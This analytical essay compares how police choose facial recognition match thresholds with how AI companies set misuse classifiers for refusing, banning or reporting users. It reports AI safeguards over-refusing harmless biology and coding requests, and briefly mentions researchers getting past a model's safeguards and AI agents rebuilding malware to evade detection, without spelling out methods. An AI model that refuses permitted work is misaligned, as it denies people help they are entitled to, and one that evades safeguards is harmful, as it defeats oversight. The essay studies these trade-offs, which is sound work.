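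A wanted man can try to avoid a face match by wearing a cap or looking at the ground, and this is more likely to work if the threshold is high. Knowing the threshold might help him a little, but he can't see his score. Knowing where the cameras are would help him far more, and the Met already announces the date, time and place of each deployment. The Met, Essex Police and the Home Office also publish their thresholds for live cameras, so the secrecy about the national database's threshold is hard to defend.

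The argument for keeping thresholds secret is stronger for passport gates. If the threshold were published, an impostor with the same software could compare his face with several stolen passports and travel on one that scored above it. EU law publishes the permitted error rates for the Entry/Exit System but not the score thresholds. This seems a sensible compromise, because outsiders can judge whether the error rates are acceptable without learning what score an impostor needs.

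A regulator can read test results in confidence, so the risk of evasion is no reason to withhold any of this from it. The Home Office could have shown the ICO the laboratory's early findings in March 2024 without helping suspects evade detection.

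## What does the law require, and who could decide instead?

A law can control a match threshold by limiting how many errors a system may make, as the EU does for its Entry/Exit System, or by naming who must choose the threshold. Most of the law in Britain, the EU and the United States instead covers who may use a system, where they may use it and what officers may do after an alert, and leaves the threshold to whoever runs the software.

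### Bridges and the missing number

The Court of Appeal's 2020 ruling in *Bridges* is still the main British precedent. The court found that South Wales Police's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One watchlist category covered "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone.

The Court of Appeal didn't make the same complaint about the threshold. The lower court had held that it was neither necessary nor practical for the rules to define the system's "sensitivity settings". The Court of Appeal overturned the lower court's conclusion about the rules as a whole, but its two objections were about people and places.

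The Court of Appeal also found that the force had breached its legal duty to consider equality, because it had never checked whether the software made more mistakes for women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer withheld its training data for commercial reasons, but the court held that this didn't excuse the force. Police must therefore investigate bias themselves, though the court didn't specify how much bias is too much.

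### Mr Thompson and his brother

On 23 February 2024, Metropolitan Police cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with young people at risk of violence, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. A court wanted the brother for breaching bail after he allegedly caused Thompson serious injury. The officers doubted they had the right person but still questioned Thompson and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after he showed a picture of his passport on his phone and they checked the police record on his brother.

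A higher threshold might not have prevented this, because brothers can look very alike. The laboratory tests behind British thresholds mostly measure how often the software confuses unrelated people, so a force could stay well within a limit on false alerts and still stop the relatives of wanted people. An officer who took Thompson's documents seriously would have been his best protection.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued the Met. The Met then rewrote its policy and paid Thompson to settle the part of the claim about the old one. The trial was about the new policy, written after officers stopped him. In April, Holgate and Farbey (2026) upheld that policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

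The claimants argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion, especially over where to put the cameras. The legal test was whether clear rules constrained that discretion or its scope depended on the will of the officers using it. The judges found that the policy's rules constrained it enough. The Met may use the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests a particular person will be. A crime hotspot must be in the worst quarter of its police area for crime or for rising crime.

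The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, meaning that its harms outweighed its benefits. That argument would have been more relevant to the threshold, because a police force's rule could set the threshold far too low and still pass a test of clarity. By May 2026, Thompson had said he intended to appeal, according to Inforrm, a media law blog.

### What the judges said about 0.64

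According to the judgment, the Met raised its match threshold in July 2024 from 0.6 to 0.62 and then, two weeks later, to 0.64. The judges did not give the reasons for these changes or name the officials who made them. They listed six conditions that every deployment must meet under the policy, none of which is a match threshold. They also wrongly described the score as a measure of likelihood, as the Court of Appeal had before them.

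The false alert figures suggest that the higher threshold helped. From January to 10 September 2024, 2.1% of alerts were false. Over the rest of the year, all 453 alerts were correct. If the earlier rate had continued, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 15,000. The new policy began on 11 September, so it may also have contributed. The judgment gives no figures for the wanted people the cameras missed, so we can't tell from it whether they missed more after the change.

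Nobody showed the judges the laboratory's test report. They relied on a police witness, who said it showed no significant differences by race or gender. That is accurate at a threshold of 0.6, but the witness's summary left out that the differences by race became significant at lower thresholds.

Even a challenge based on proportionality might not have led the court to weigh errors as the expected-cost rule does. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal treated the effect of a scan on someone the police don't stop as negligible, and held that it didn't carry more weight because many other people were scanned too. The ICO's *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the benefits, arguing that adding up many minor harms across the population shouldn't justify using the technology in a way that seriously harms a few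 people. If both are right, neither the total number of minor thefts nor the total number of scans can settle where the threshold should be. The choice would then depend mainly on how bad it is to stop the wrong person and how bad it is to miss a dangerous one.

### The planned British law

The government announced legislation on 4 November 2026. The Home Office says the legislation will require police to use facial recognition proportionately and only where they believe wanted people could be present. Independent testers will have to check the software for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog will advise on standards and, in extreme cases, could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology.

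Ministers will write the code of practice that police must follow, though they will consult the watchdog. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) had suggested that the watchdog would set the rules on bias, perhaps in a code approved by Parliament. The change is close to the ICO's proposal that ministers write any codes and Parliament approve them, so that those responsible for policy settle conflicts between legal duties. The ICO also warned that regulators usually can't enforce a code directly and have to rely on the law behind it.

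The consultation also said that Parliament, ministers, oversight bodies and police should share the burden of "threshold setting". Here "threshold" meant the point at which an intrusion on privacy is justified, not the match score.

Neither the November announcement nor the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) mentions a match threshold or a maximum error rate. In the statement, the commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan but asked who would judge whether a particular use was effective and acceptable, and how national technical standards would emerge. Any threshold rule would have to come from the answers. He had also seen police forces use live cameras in different ways, and the public seems to want more consistency. In research for the ICO, 91% of people said all forces should follow the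 same rules on facial recognition, but only 42% thought they did.

### Europe: judges approve the use, developers declare the accuracy

The EU's AI Act has banned most live facial recognition by police in public places since February 2025. Its exceptions cover imminent threats to life, terrorist attacks, and searches for missing people, victims of certain crimes and suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can rely on these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours.

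The Act specifies who decides whether police may switch the cameras on, but not who sets the threshold. It requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy". These systems include remote face identification and software that public bodies use to decide on benefits. The developer must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions, but accuracy depends on the threshold, so the declared figure no longer applies if a customer changes the threshold.

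Before anyone acts on an identification from such a system, two trained people must separately confirm it. But a country can exempt police, border and immigration authorities by law if it considers the requirement disproportionate, and a false match at those agencies can lead to an arrest or detention. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

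An EU court ruling from December 2023 may do more to establish who is responsible for a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for someone who was then refused a loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. Otherwise the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the applicant would have to ask a lender that couldn't explain it.

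Under this reasoning, a contractor that scores benefit claims can't always avoid responsibility by saying that officials make the final decision. The court didn't say exactly how heavily officials must rely on the score, but an agency could measure how often its staff depart from it. Copenhagen's staff drop most of the cases that Denmark's fraud models flag, so they don't follow the flags automatically. Michigan's fraud findings, which a computer made, would be at the other extreme. The ruling also sets no error rate. It interprets the EU's general data protection law, and a separate directive covers the police.

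### The United States: no number in the Constitution, one in Virginia

American police need probable cause for an arrest, and the Supreme Court has refused to express it as a percentage. Judges look at all the evidence, so an arrest can be lawful even if the software that first suggested the suspect is often wrong.

In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a man accused of robbery information about the face search that had led police to him, including the software's error rates. The ruling helps him challenge that search, but it doesn't limit the errors police may accept in others.

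Some limits on arrests come from legislatures and settlements. Washington State forbids police to use a face match as the sole basis for probable cause, and Detroit accepted a stricter rule when it settled with Robert Williams. Virginia's 2022 law bars police from citing face matches in applications for arrest and search warrants, although a defendant can use one as evidence of innocence.

Virginia also sets a minimum accuracy, which is rare. Police may use only software that has achieved a true positive rate of at least 98% in a NIST test, with minimal differences between demographic groups. But the law doesn't limit false positives at that level. In the British test, Cognitec's software would have easily met the 98% requirement at a threshold of 0.70, but about a third of searches for people who weren't in the database returned a false match.

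### Who is best placed to choose?

No candidate has all the qualities needed to set a threshold.

| Who decides | Knowledge | Legitimacy | Speed | Conflict of interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor | Knows the software but not the local crowd | None | Immediate | Wants to sell the product |
| Operational commander | Knows the threat and the location | Limited | Minutes | Gets blamed for missed suspects |
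| Ethics committee | Depends on its members | Advisory | Weeks | The police may appoint it |
| Independent regulator | Can compare tests from every force | Comes from Parliament | Months | Small, if its funding is secure |
| Legislature | Needs technical advice | Strongest | Years | Fears blame for crimes |
| Court | Sees what the parties bring | Strong on rights, weak on policy | Years | Small |
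| Citizens' panel | Needs teaching | Good if chosen by lot | Months | Small |

The vendor has tested its software at many settings, so its recommendation is useful, but its interest in a sale is a good reason for someone else to decide. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026), in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*, report that British police officers they interviewed were worryingly susceptible to "snake oil". Some vendors were repackaging basic tools as bespoke AI without disclosing how they worked.

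Commanders can act much faster than courts. The Met raised its threshold twice in July 2024, while the judgment in the case Thompson brought that May came nearly two years later. A commander may also know that an attacker is on the way to a concert, which no legislature could have anticipated. But commanders will probably face an inquiry if they miss the attacker, and may hear nothing more about ten mistaken stops. The national police chiefs had similar incentives when they lowered the database threshold after forces complained about losing matches.

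Courts are poorly suited to setting the threshold in advance. Holgate and Farbey said their role was to resolve questions of law, not to make policy decisions for the police. They also refused to admit a professor's mathematical analysis of where the Met's policy allowed cameras, because they didn't need it to decide the legal question. That was reasonable in that case, but a body choosing a threshold has to study this kind of evidence. Courts are better suited to deciding afterwards whether a particular stop or arrest was lawful.

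An ethics committee can question a police force before the force acts. Essex's committee gave useful advice, but it did not recommend a threshold and had no power to impose one.

Parliament has the best claim to decide how many innocent people police may stop in order to find one suspect, but it is slow. The Home Office promised to respond to its consultation within 12 weeks but took almost nine months from the closing date, and the bill is still to come. If every vendor software update required a new law, the law would always be out of date. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government’s Consultation on New Legal Framework*, suggests putting the general rules and main safeguards in an act of Parliament and the details in secondary legislation, which ministers can change more easily.

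A regulator could do the technical work. Oswald and colleagues want one to approve high-risk uses in advance, with software that is already certified. Liberty, a human rights group, also called for independent authorisation in its response to the Home Office, and wants legislation to list the permitted purposes. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* goes further, proposing that an independent body be able to refuse any request to use live cameras.

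The regulator might be able to check every live deployment, since Essex has run only 76. But police search the national database 25,000 times a month, so checking each search would mean about 800 decisions a day. For those searches, it makes more sense for the regulator to approve the software and the threshold, then audit a sample of the results.

Citizens could help with the value judgement. In the Home Office's survey of 3,920 adults, 89% said live facial recognition was acceptable for murder, 76% for burglary, theft or robbery, and 56% for antisocial behaviour. This suggests that people would accept more false alerts in a search for a murderer than in one for a vandal, but the survey didn't cover false alerts. A citizens' panel could be asked about them directly. In the invented crowd of 50,000, its members would have to decide whether finding three more wanted people was worth 45 more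 false alerts. They would need to know who was on the watchlist and what happens during a stop, but they wouldn't need to understand similarity scores.

These jobs can be divided. Parliament, or ministers with its approval, could set limits on errors after hearing from such a panel. The regulator could work out which threshold keeps each product within those limits. Commanders could then choose a stricter setting, or ask for a temporary exception in an emergency and explain it afterwards. But everyone involved could blame someone else for a bad threshold, so the law would need to specify who approves the final number.

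### Fix the score or the error rate?

A rule that fixes a score is easy to check, because an inspector can look at the settings and see 0.64. But it works for only one version of one product. Suppose a software update gives strangers slightly higher scores, so that a threshold of 0.64 produces one false alert per 2,500 faces instead of one per 25,000. The force would still be obeying the rule. If the rule instead allowed one false alert per 25,000 faces, the force would have to find a new threshold before using the update.

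An error limit is harder to enforce because somebody has to measure the errors. To be 95% confident that the false alert rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs to scan about 3,000 faces without a false alert. For a limit of one in 25,000, the tester needs about 75,000 faces. That is far too many for a test with volunteers, but a busy police force can scan that many people in a few days. The regulator could therefore check false alerts in real deployments and use volunteers to measure how many people the cameras miss.

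Real deployments can also give quite different results from a laboratory. Between January and early September 2024, the Met had one false alert per 33,435 faces, mostly at a threshold of 0.6. The laboratory's rate at 0.6 was one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 images, and the Met's lists were usually at least that long. A limit based only on the laboratory's figure would have allowed more than five times as many false alerts as the Met had.

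A police force can meet a limit on false alerts per face scanned and still stop mostly the wrong people at a site where few wanted people pass. A second limit, on the share of alerts that are false, would make the force raise its threshold or move its cameras.

The government's plan to allow cameras only where wanted people could be present has a similar aim. But a wanted person could nearly always be present on a busy street in a large city.

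## How should AI companies decide whom to block, ban or report?

Companies that run AI chatbots also look for a few dangerous people among a very large number of users. They use misuse classifiers, which are models that score conversations for signs of dangerous or criminal use. A high score usually leads to a refused request at worst. But a company can also give a user's name to the police, who can search a home or make an arrest, and each company decides for itself how much evidence it needs to report someone.

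### From a flagged message to the police

The mildest response is to refuse a request or answer it more cautiously, which software can do within seconds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, often sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead, which it calls a fallback. A company can also keep the conversation for closer analysis. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a policy of retaining all traffic on the company's most capable class of models for 30 days. In May 2025, Anthropic described how slower, more powerful classifiers look for misuse that the instant ones miss.

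After that, a person may read the conversation. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its process in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Trained reviewers look at a flagged conversation along with the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A ban may cover the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

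Of blocking, banning and reporting, only reporting directly invites coercive action by the state. If OpenAI wrongly reports someone, police may come to their home, whereas a user wrongly refused an answer by ChatGPT can look for it elsewhere.

### The account OpenAI banned but didn't report

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, then killed herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

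O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had flagged the account. Reviewers had considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police, and found no "credible and imminent planning". ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the conversations described violent scenarios and that employees discussed going to the police.

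According to the website SeekYourSounds, OpenAI avoids over-enforcement because it can be distressing when police turn up at a user's home. That distress would also count under the expected-cost rule.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria. A case can now qualify even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if the company found it today. She said work on the new criteria had begun several months before the letter, apparently before the attack. After meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI also promised to give the country's police a direct contact and to review the thresholds in its automated systems periodically.

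The new criteria would have caught this account, but that is weak evidence that they are right, because any company can catch a known miss by loosening its criteria far enough. The number of harmless users it then reports as well matters more. OpenAI could find out by applying the old and new criteria to the same thousand past cases and counting the extra referrals.

Better enforcement of the ban might also have mattered more than a lower threshold. After police named the attacker, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting returning users had missed.

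OpenAI made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that it also gave no earlier figure for comparison, though regular reports are due to start in early 2027. The most useful addition would be the outcome of each referral. If 2 of 200 referrals concerned someone who would otherwise have attacked, reporting all 200 made sense only if a missed attacker is at least 99 times as bad as a needless report. If 50 did, the ratio need only be 3. Many people would accept either ratio when lives are at stake, but OpenAI should know roughly which one it is choosing.

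### A duty to warn?

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The local school board joined the suit, which relies on California law. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied the suit's central duty to an AI company.

In December, OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss this and related lawsuits. It argued that it doesn't have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

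Those numbers support OpenAI's case that the model behaved cautiously. They also suggest that the number of refusals across a person's conversations could be a better warning than any single message. But to use that count, OpenAI would need to know how many harmless people, such as crime novelists, are refused about as often.

If courts impose a duty to warn, companies will have a strong reason to report more people. Bereaved families can sue a company that missed an attacker, but a person reported wrongly may never learn which company did it. British police chiefs faced a similar imbalance when they restored a low match threshold after forces complained about lost matches. A legislature could offset the pressure by requiring companies to publish how many of their reports were needless.

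### One billion conversations

Suppose users hold one billion conversations with a chatbot, 100 of those conversations are dangerous, and a classifier flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 95 dangerous conversations and about a million harmless ones, so about one flag in 10,500 would be correct.

At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 83,000 hours. About 50 full-time staff could handle that if the billion conversations took place over a year, but if they took place in a day, the company would need more than 10,000 reviewers. It therefore has good reason to add a second automated stage before human review.

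| | Dangerous | Harmless | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All conversations | 100 | 1 billion | – |
| After the first stage | 95 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| After an independent second stage | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| After a second stage that shares many errors | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |

The third row assumes that the second stage has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. Together, the two stages leave 1,090 flags, about 90 of them correct. That is a large improvement over the first stage alone, and it misses only five more dangerous conversations.

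But a second classifier that reads the same words will probably make many of the same mistakes. Both may flag a novelist who plots a poisoning in detail. The second classifier also gets only conversations that already look dangerous, as a face examiner gets only lookalikes. In the last row, it wrongly flags 10% of these conversations instead of 0.1%, and fewer than one flag in 1,000 is right.

A second stage is more useful if it uses different information from the first, such as the person's earlier conversations. Angela Lipps's bank records cleared her in the Fargo fraud case because they did not depend on her appearance.

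### How much evidence does each response need?

The expected-cost rule sets a separate threshold for each response, because a needless refusal does much less harm than a needless police report. In these invented weights, a needless refusal counts as 1.

| Response | Harm if the user is harmless | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Act when the chance of danger exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
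| Refuse | 1 | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| Have a person read the conversation | 10 | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| Ban the user | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5% |
| Report to the police | 10,000 | 30,000 | 25% |

The third column covers only the harm each response would prevent beyond what earlier responses prevent, not the full harm of an attack. Once the model has refused to help design a weapon, a ban or a police report prevents less harm than it otherwise would.

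With these weights, a flag from the first stage easily justifies a refusal, even though the flag is almost certainly wrong, but it doesn't quite justify having a stranger read the conversation. If an independent second stage also flags the conversation, the 8% chance that the flag is right is enough to justify having a person read it, and even a ban, but not a police report.

Suppose a reviewer then confirms 80% of the dangerous cases and 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves 72 dangerous users and 50 harmless ones, a precision of 59%, which is enough to call the police. If the second stage had shared many of the first stage's errors, the same reviewer would confirm 72 dangerous users and 5,000 harmless ones. As in face recognition, human review does not make up for a weak earlier stage.

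Different weights would give different percentages, but it is hard to think of reasonable weights that would let a company report someone on evidence just strong enough to justify a refusal.

### How often do Anthropic's safeguards stop harmless requests?

Anthropic publishes some figures on this, mostly for Claude Fable, the version of its most capable model that anyone can use. In September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model.

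Anthropic also gave benchmark scores for the same model with looser safeguards. The software blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than this version on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. The company attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that had triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Comparing the two versions is a good way to measure false positives because only the safeguards differ.

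*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic said that any safeguard triggered in under 5% of sessions.

The figure of under 5% is an average over everyone, including people who only want help with a spreadsheet. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes two outside tests of Fable 5. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. A biologist could therefore be refused far more often than an accountant using the same product.

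A session rate also doesn't separate correct flags from wrong ones. If 5% of a billion sessions triggered a safeguard and only 100 were dangerous, the safeguard would affect nearly 50 million harmless sessions.

Whether a flag is a false positive depends on what the company meant to block. Anthropic deliberately blocks "dual-use" requests, which could serve good or bad purposes, in fields such as virology and toxicology. A flag on a vaccine researcher's virology question is correct by the company's definition, so Anthropic could in principle block every vaccine researcher and still report no false positives.

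### Why Anthropic blocks so much

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It launched Fable 5 with almost every biology query blocked, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months.

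This applies the expected-cost rule, and the argument is strong. A fallback also does less harm than a refusal because another capable model still answers. A student asking about cell division may lose nothing, but a company developing a drug may have wanted Fable because of how it differs from the other model.

The August update shows that engineers can sometimes avoid the trade-off. Anthropic rewrote the rules that teach the classifier what to block, consulted outside experts and retrained it on new data. It also checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. The new classifier is better if it catches as many dangerous requests as the old one did.

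A company isn't always free to choose whom to block. On 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests in routine coding more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

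Anthropic also tested several weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that they could do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem, but if it is right, the extra false alarms prevented very little harm. Anthropic still benefited from them if they helped get its best model back on the market. A threshold set under that pressure reflects the harm a miss would do to the company as well as to the public.

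Users can object to a safeguard only if they know about it. Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's limits on requests about developing advanced AI models. In June it made them visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", as Fortune (2026) reported. A company that hides a safeguard also loses users' complaints, one of the few ways it can learn about false positives.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

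Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Base rates are a good reason for this. In the billion conversations, one in 10 million is dangerous, and a flag from the first classifier raises the chance that a conversation is dangerous to about 0.01%. If only one conversation in a billion is dangerous among vetted laboratories, the same flag raises the chance to about 0.0001%, below the 0.001% at which the invented weights justify a refusal. Needless refusals also do more harm in a laboratory developing a vaccine, so its threshold should be higher still.

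The weak point is the vetting. A criminal may steal a vetted user's account, and an honest researcher without a well-known employer may struggle to get one. The company also decides who counts as a legitimate scientist, which is a larger power than choosing a cut-off.

Exemptions also need monitoring. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to stop biological weapons work didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic itself disclosed this. The threshold had no effect on those conversations because the classifiers weren't scoring them.

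### Thresholds for a model's abilities

AI companies also use the word "threshold" in their safety frameworks, where it refers to what a model can do. Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

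A capability threshold helps a company decide what safeguards a model needs before release. A misuse classifier's threshold determines how suspicious a conversation must look to trigger one of those safeguards. The first affects the second, because a more capable model can do more damage if the classifier misses a dangerous request. Anthropic said it kept a wide safety margin in cybersecurity because of Fable 5.1's greater hacking ability.

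Capability thresholds are also harder to check. Testers can count a classifier's errors over millions of decisions, but a company judges each new model only once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its November model had not reached CB-2, but wanted to know what test result would have changed the company's mind. The definitions can change too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new chemical and biological weapons among the changes to its framework.

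### Apple's thirty images

Apple once published the kind of figures that AI companies mostly keep private. In August 2021, it announced a plan to find known child abuse images among the photos that iPhone users upload to iCloud. Software would reduce each photo to a short code and compare it with the codes of images that child protection organisations had identified.

Apple chose an error target before setting its match threshold. According to its *Security Threat Model Review* (2021), the target was a chance of less than one in a trillion per year of wrongly flagging any given account. To meet it, Apple expected to require about 30 matching images before its staff could look at any of them. If the staff confirmed the matches, Apple would disable the account and send a report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which works with the police.

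Requiring many matches instead of one greatly reduces the risk of a false alarm. In Apple's tests, the software made three false matches in 100 million photographs. To be safe, the company assumed a rate of one in a million, about 30 times higher. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photographs would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one false match, so a threshold of one image would have been far too low. With a threshold of 30, even someone with five million photographs would have only about a 3 in 100 trillion chance of reaching it through false matches alone, if the errors were independent.

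False matches might not be independent of each other. A parent who takes 40 nearly identical pictures of a child in the bath could get several false matches from one chance resemblance. Apple planned a second, independent matching test on its servers, partly to catch images that someone had altered to produce a false match. Human reviewers would then have made the final check.

Apple paused the plan in September 2021 after heavy criticism and dropped it in December 2022. Many critics feared that governments would press the company to search for other kinds of images, such as political ones. An error rate of one in a trillion doesn't address that objection, because a system could find political images just as accurately if it were set to search for them.

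### What can companies borrow from public bodies?

AI companies can learn from the mistakes police and welfare agencies have made with thresholds. One mistake is using a single threshold for very different purposes, as the Police National Database does for murders and stolen bicycles. AI companies already do better, because they plan to take some steps on less evidence than a police report requires. Under OpenAI's October plans, ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs, and will be able to end conversations that fixate on violence.

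Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI is also working on applying its stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even without any sign of violent intent. Some adults will be misclassified as minors and get less information. That is tolerable for an answer about weapons, but using a predicted age as a reason to call the police would be unacceptable.

Companies could also fix their error limits in advance, as the EU did for its border system and Apple did for photographs. A company might require that at least one in four of its reports to police concern a real threat, and that its biology classifier block no more than one in 1,000 questions from medical students. It would be best to choose these numbers before a launch or an attack adds pressure to favour one kind of error.

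When a company changes a threshold, it should record who approved the change, why, and how many more errors of each kind it expects. Essex Police's procedure requires officers to record full reasons for going below the minimum. Anthropic's posts about Fable explain several changes in detail. O'Leary's letter gives OpenAI's reasons for loosening its criteria, but not the number of additional people the company expected to report.

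Outside testing is already common, but it concentrates on misses, the harmful requests that safeguards fail to block. Outsiders paid by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours looking for ways past Fable 5's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute and a US government centre also tested the safeguards. The outside figures on needless refusals came from benchmark firms that were trying to measure something else. A tester should measure both kinds of error on the same version of a classifier, as the National Physical Laboratory does for face recognition.

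Appeals are a poor substitute for such tests. OpenAI lets banned users appeal, and a successful appeal reveals a mistake, but harmless users may not bother, especially if a rival chatbot is free. Michigan's unemployment agency treated unanswered letters as signs of fraud, and a company would make a similar error if it assumed that every ban without an appeal was correct.

### Where the comparison breaks down

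Precision depends heavily on how many conversations are dangerous, which nobody knows. If 10 in the billion were dangerous instead of 100, the independent two-stage system would still produce about 1,000 flags, but fewer than 1% of them would be correct. If 1,000 were dangerous, nearly half the flags would be correct. A police force can at least count the people on its watchlist, though it can't know how many of them will walk past the camera.

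AI companies couldn't reliably use random checks to estimate how many dangerous conversations they miss, though such checks gave Rotterdam a fair estimate of how many welfare claims were wrong. If staff read 3,000 unflagged conversations out of a billion and found nothing dangerous, as many as a million of the billion could still be dangerous. Companies can instead write their own test cases, much as police test face recognition by sending volunteers past a camera. But an employee pretending to be a terrorist may write nothing like a real one, whereas a volunteer's face is a fair substitute for a wanted person's face.

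False positives are much easier to measure than misses, because harmless conversations are plentiful. A company could take 100,000 questions from medical students and count how many its classifier blocks. So companies can't justify withholding figures on needless refusals by saying that misses are hard to measure.

Police can usually check a face match by establishing who someone is, but they may never learn whether a prediction of violence was right. If officers visit a user and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or the user may never have planned anything. OpenAI should probably ask police how each of its 200 quarterly referrals ended, but many of the answers would be ambiguous. Attacks are also so rare that a company might have only a few confirmed cases to learn from. Tumbler Ridge is one, but building a system around the way one person wrote would be a mistake.

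Unlike a face, an adversary's behavior can change to avoid detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking group, apparently linked to the Russian state, whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. People who try to misuse chatbots also learn from refusals. A classifier that catches 95% of misusers overall might catch 99% of the careless ones but only half of the skilled ones, who are probably the most dangerous. It might also perform worse six months later. Companies therefore need to repeat their tests often, and they have a better reason than most public bodies to keep the exact scores secret. They could still publish their error limits.

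The hardest problem is that some possible harms are enormous. In the table of invented weights, a police report prevents 30,000 units of harm and is justified if the chance of danger is at least 25%. If the danger is a pandemic and a report would prevent 1,000 times as much harm, the required chance drops to about 0.03%. The 0.09% precision of the weaker two-stage system would then be enough, and under the rule the company should report about 100,000 people. With a large enough estimate of the harm, the rule would justify reporting almost anyone.

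Someone who worries about pandemics could reply that the harm really is that large, and that it would be irrational to ignore it because the number is inconvenient. This is a good argument for refusing requests at a tiny probability of misuse, as Anthropic does, but a much weaker one for police reports. Most people who ask about a dangerous virus couldn't make one, and those whom the model refuses have already lost its help, so a report prevents far less expected harm than a pandemic would cause. The company can also look for more evidence before it involves the police.

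The rule as stated also treats each report separately, although police have limited time. If they received 100,000 names and could properly investigate 1,000 of them chosen at random, they would probably reach only one of the 90 dangerous people. If they instead received the 1,090 names from the independent system, they would reach more than 80.
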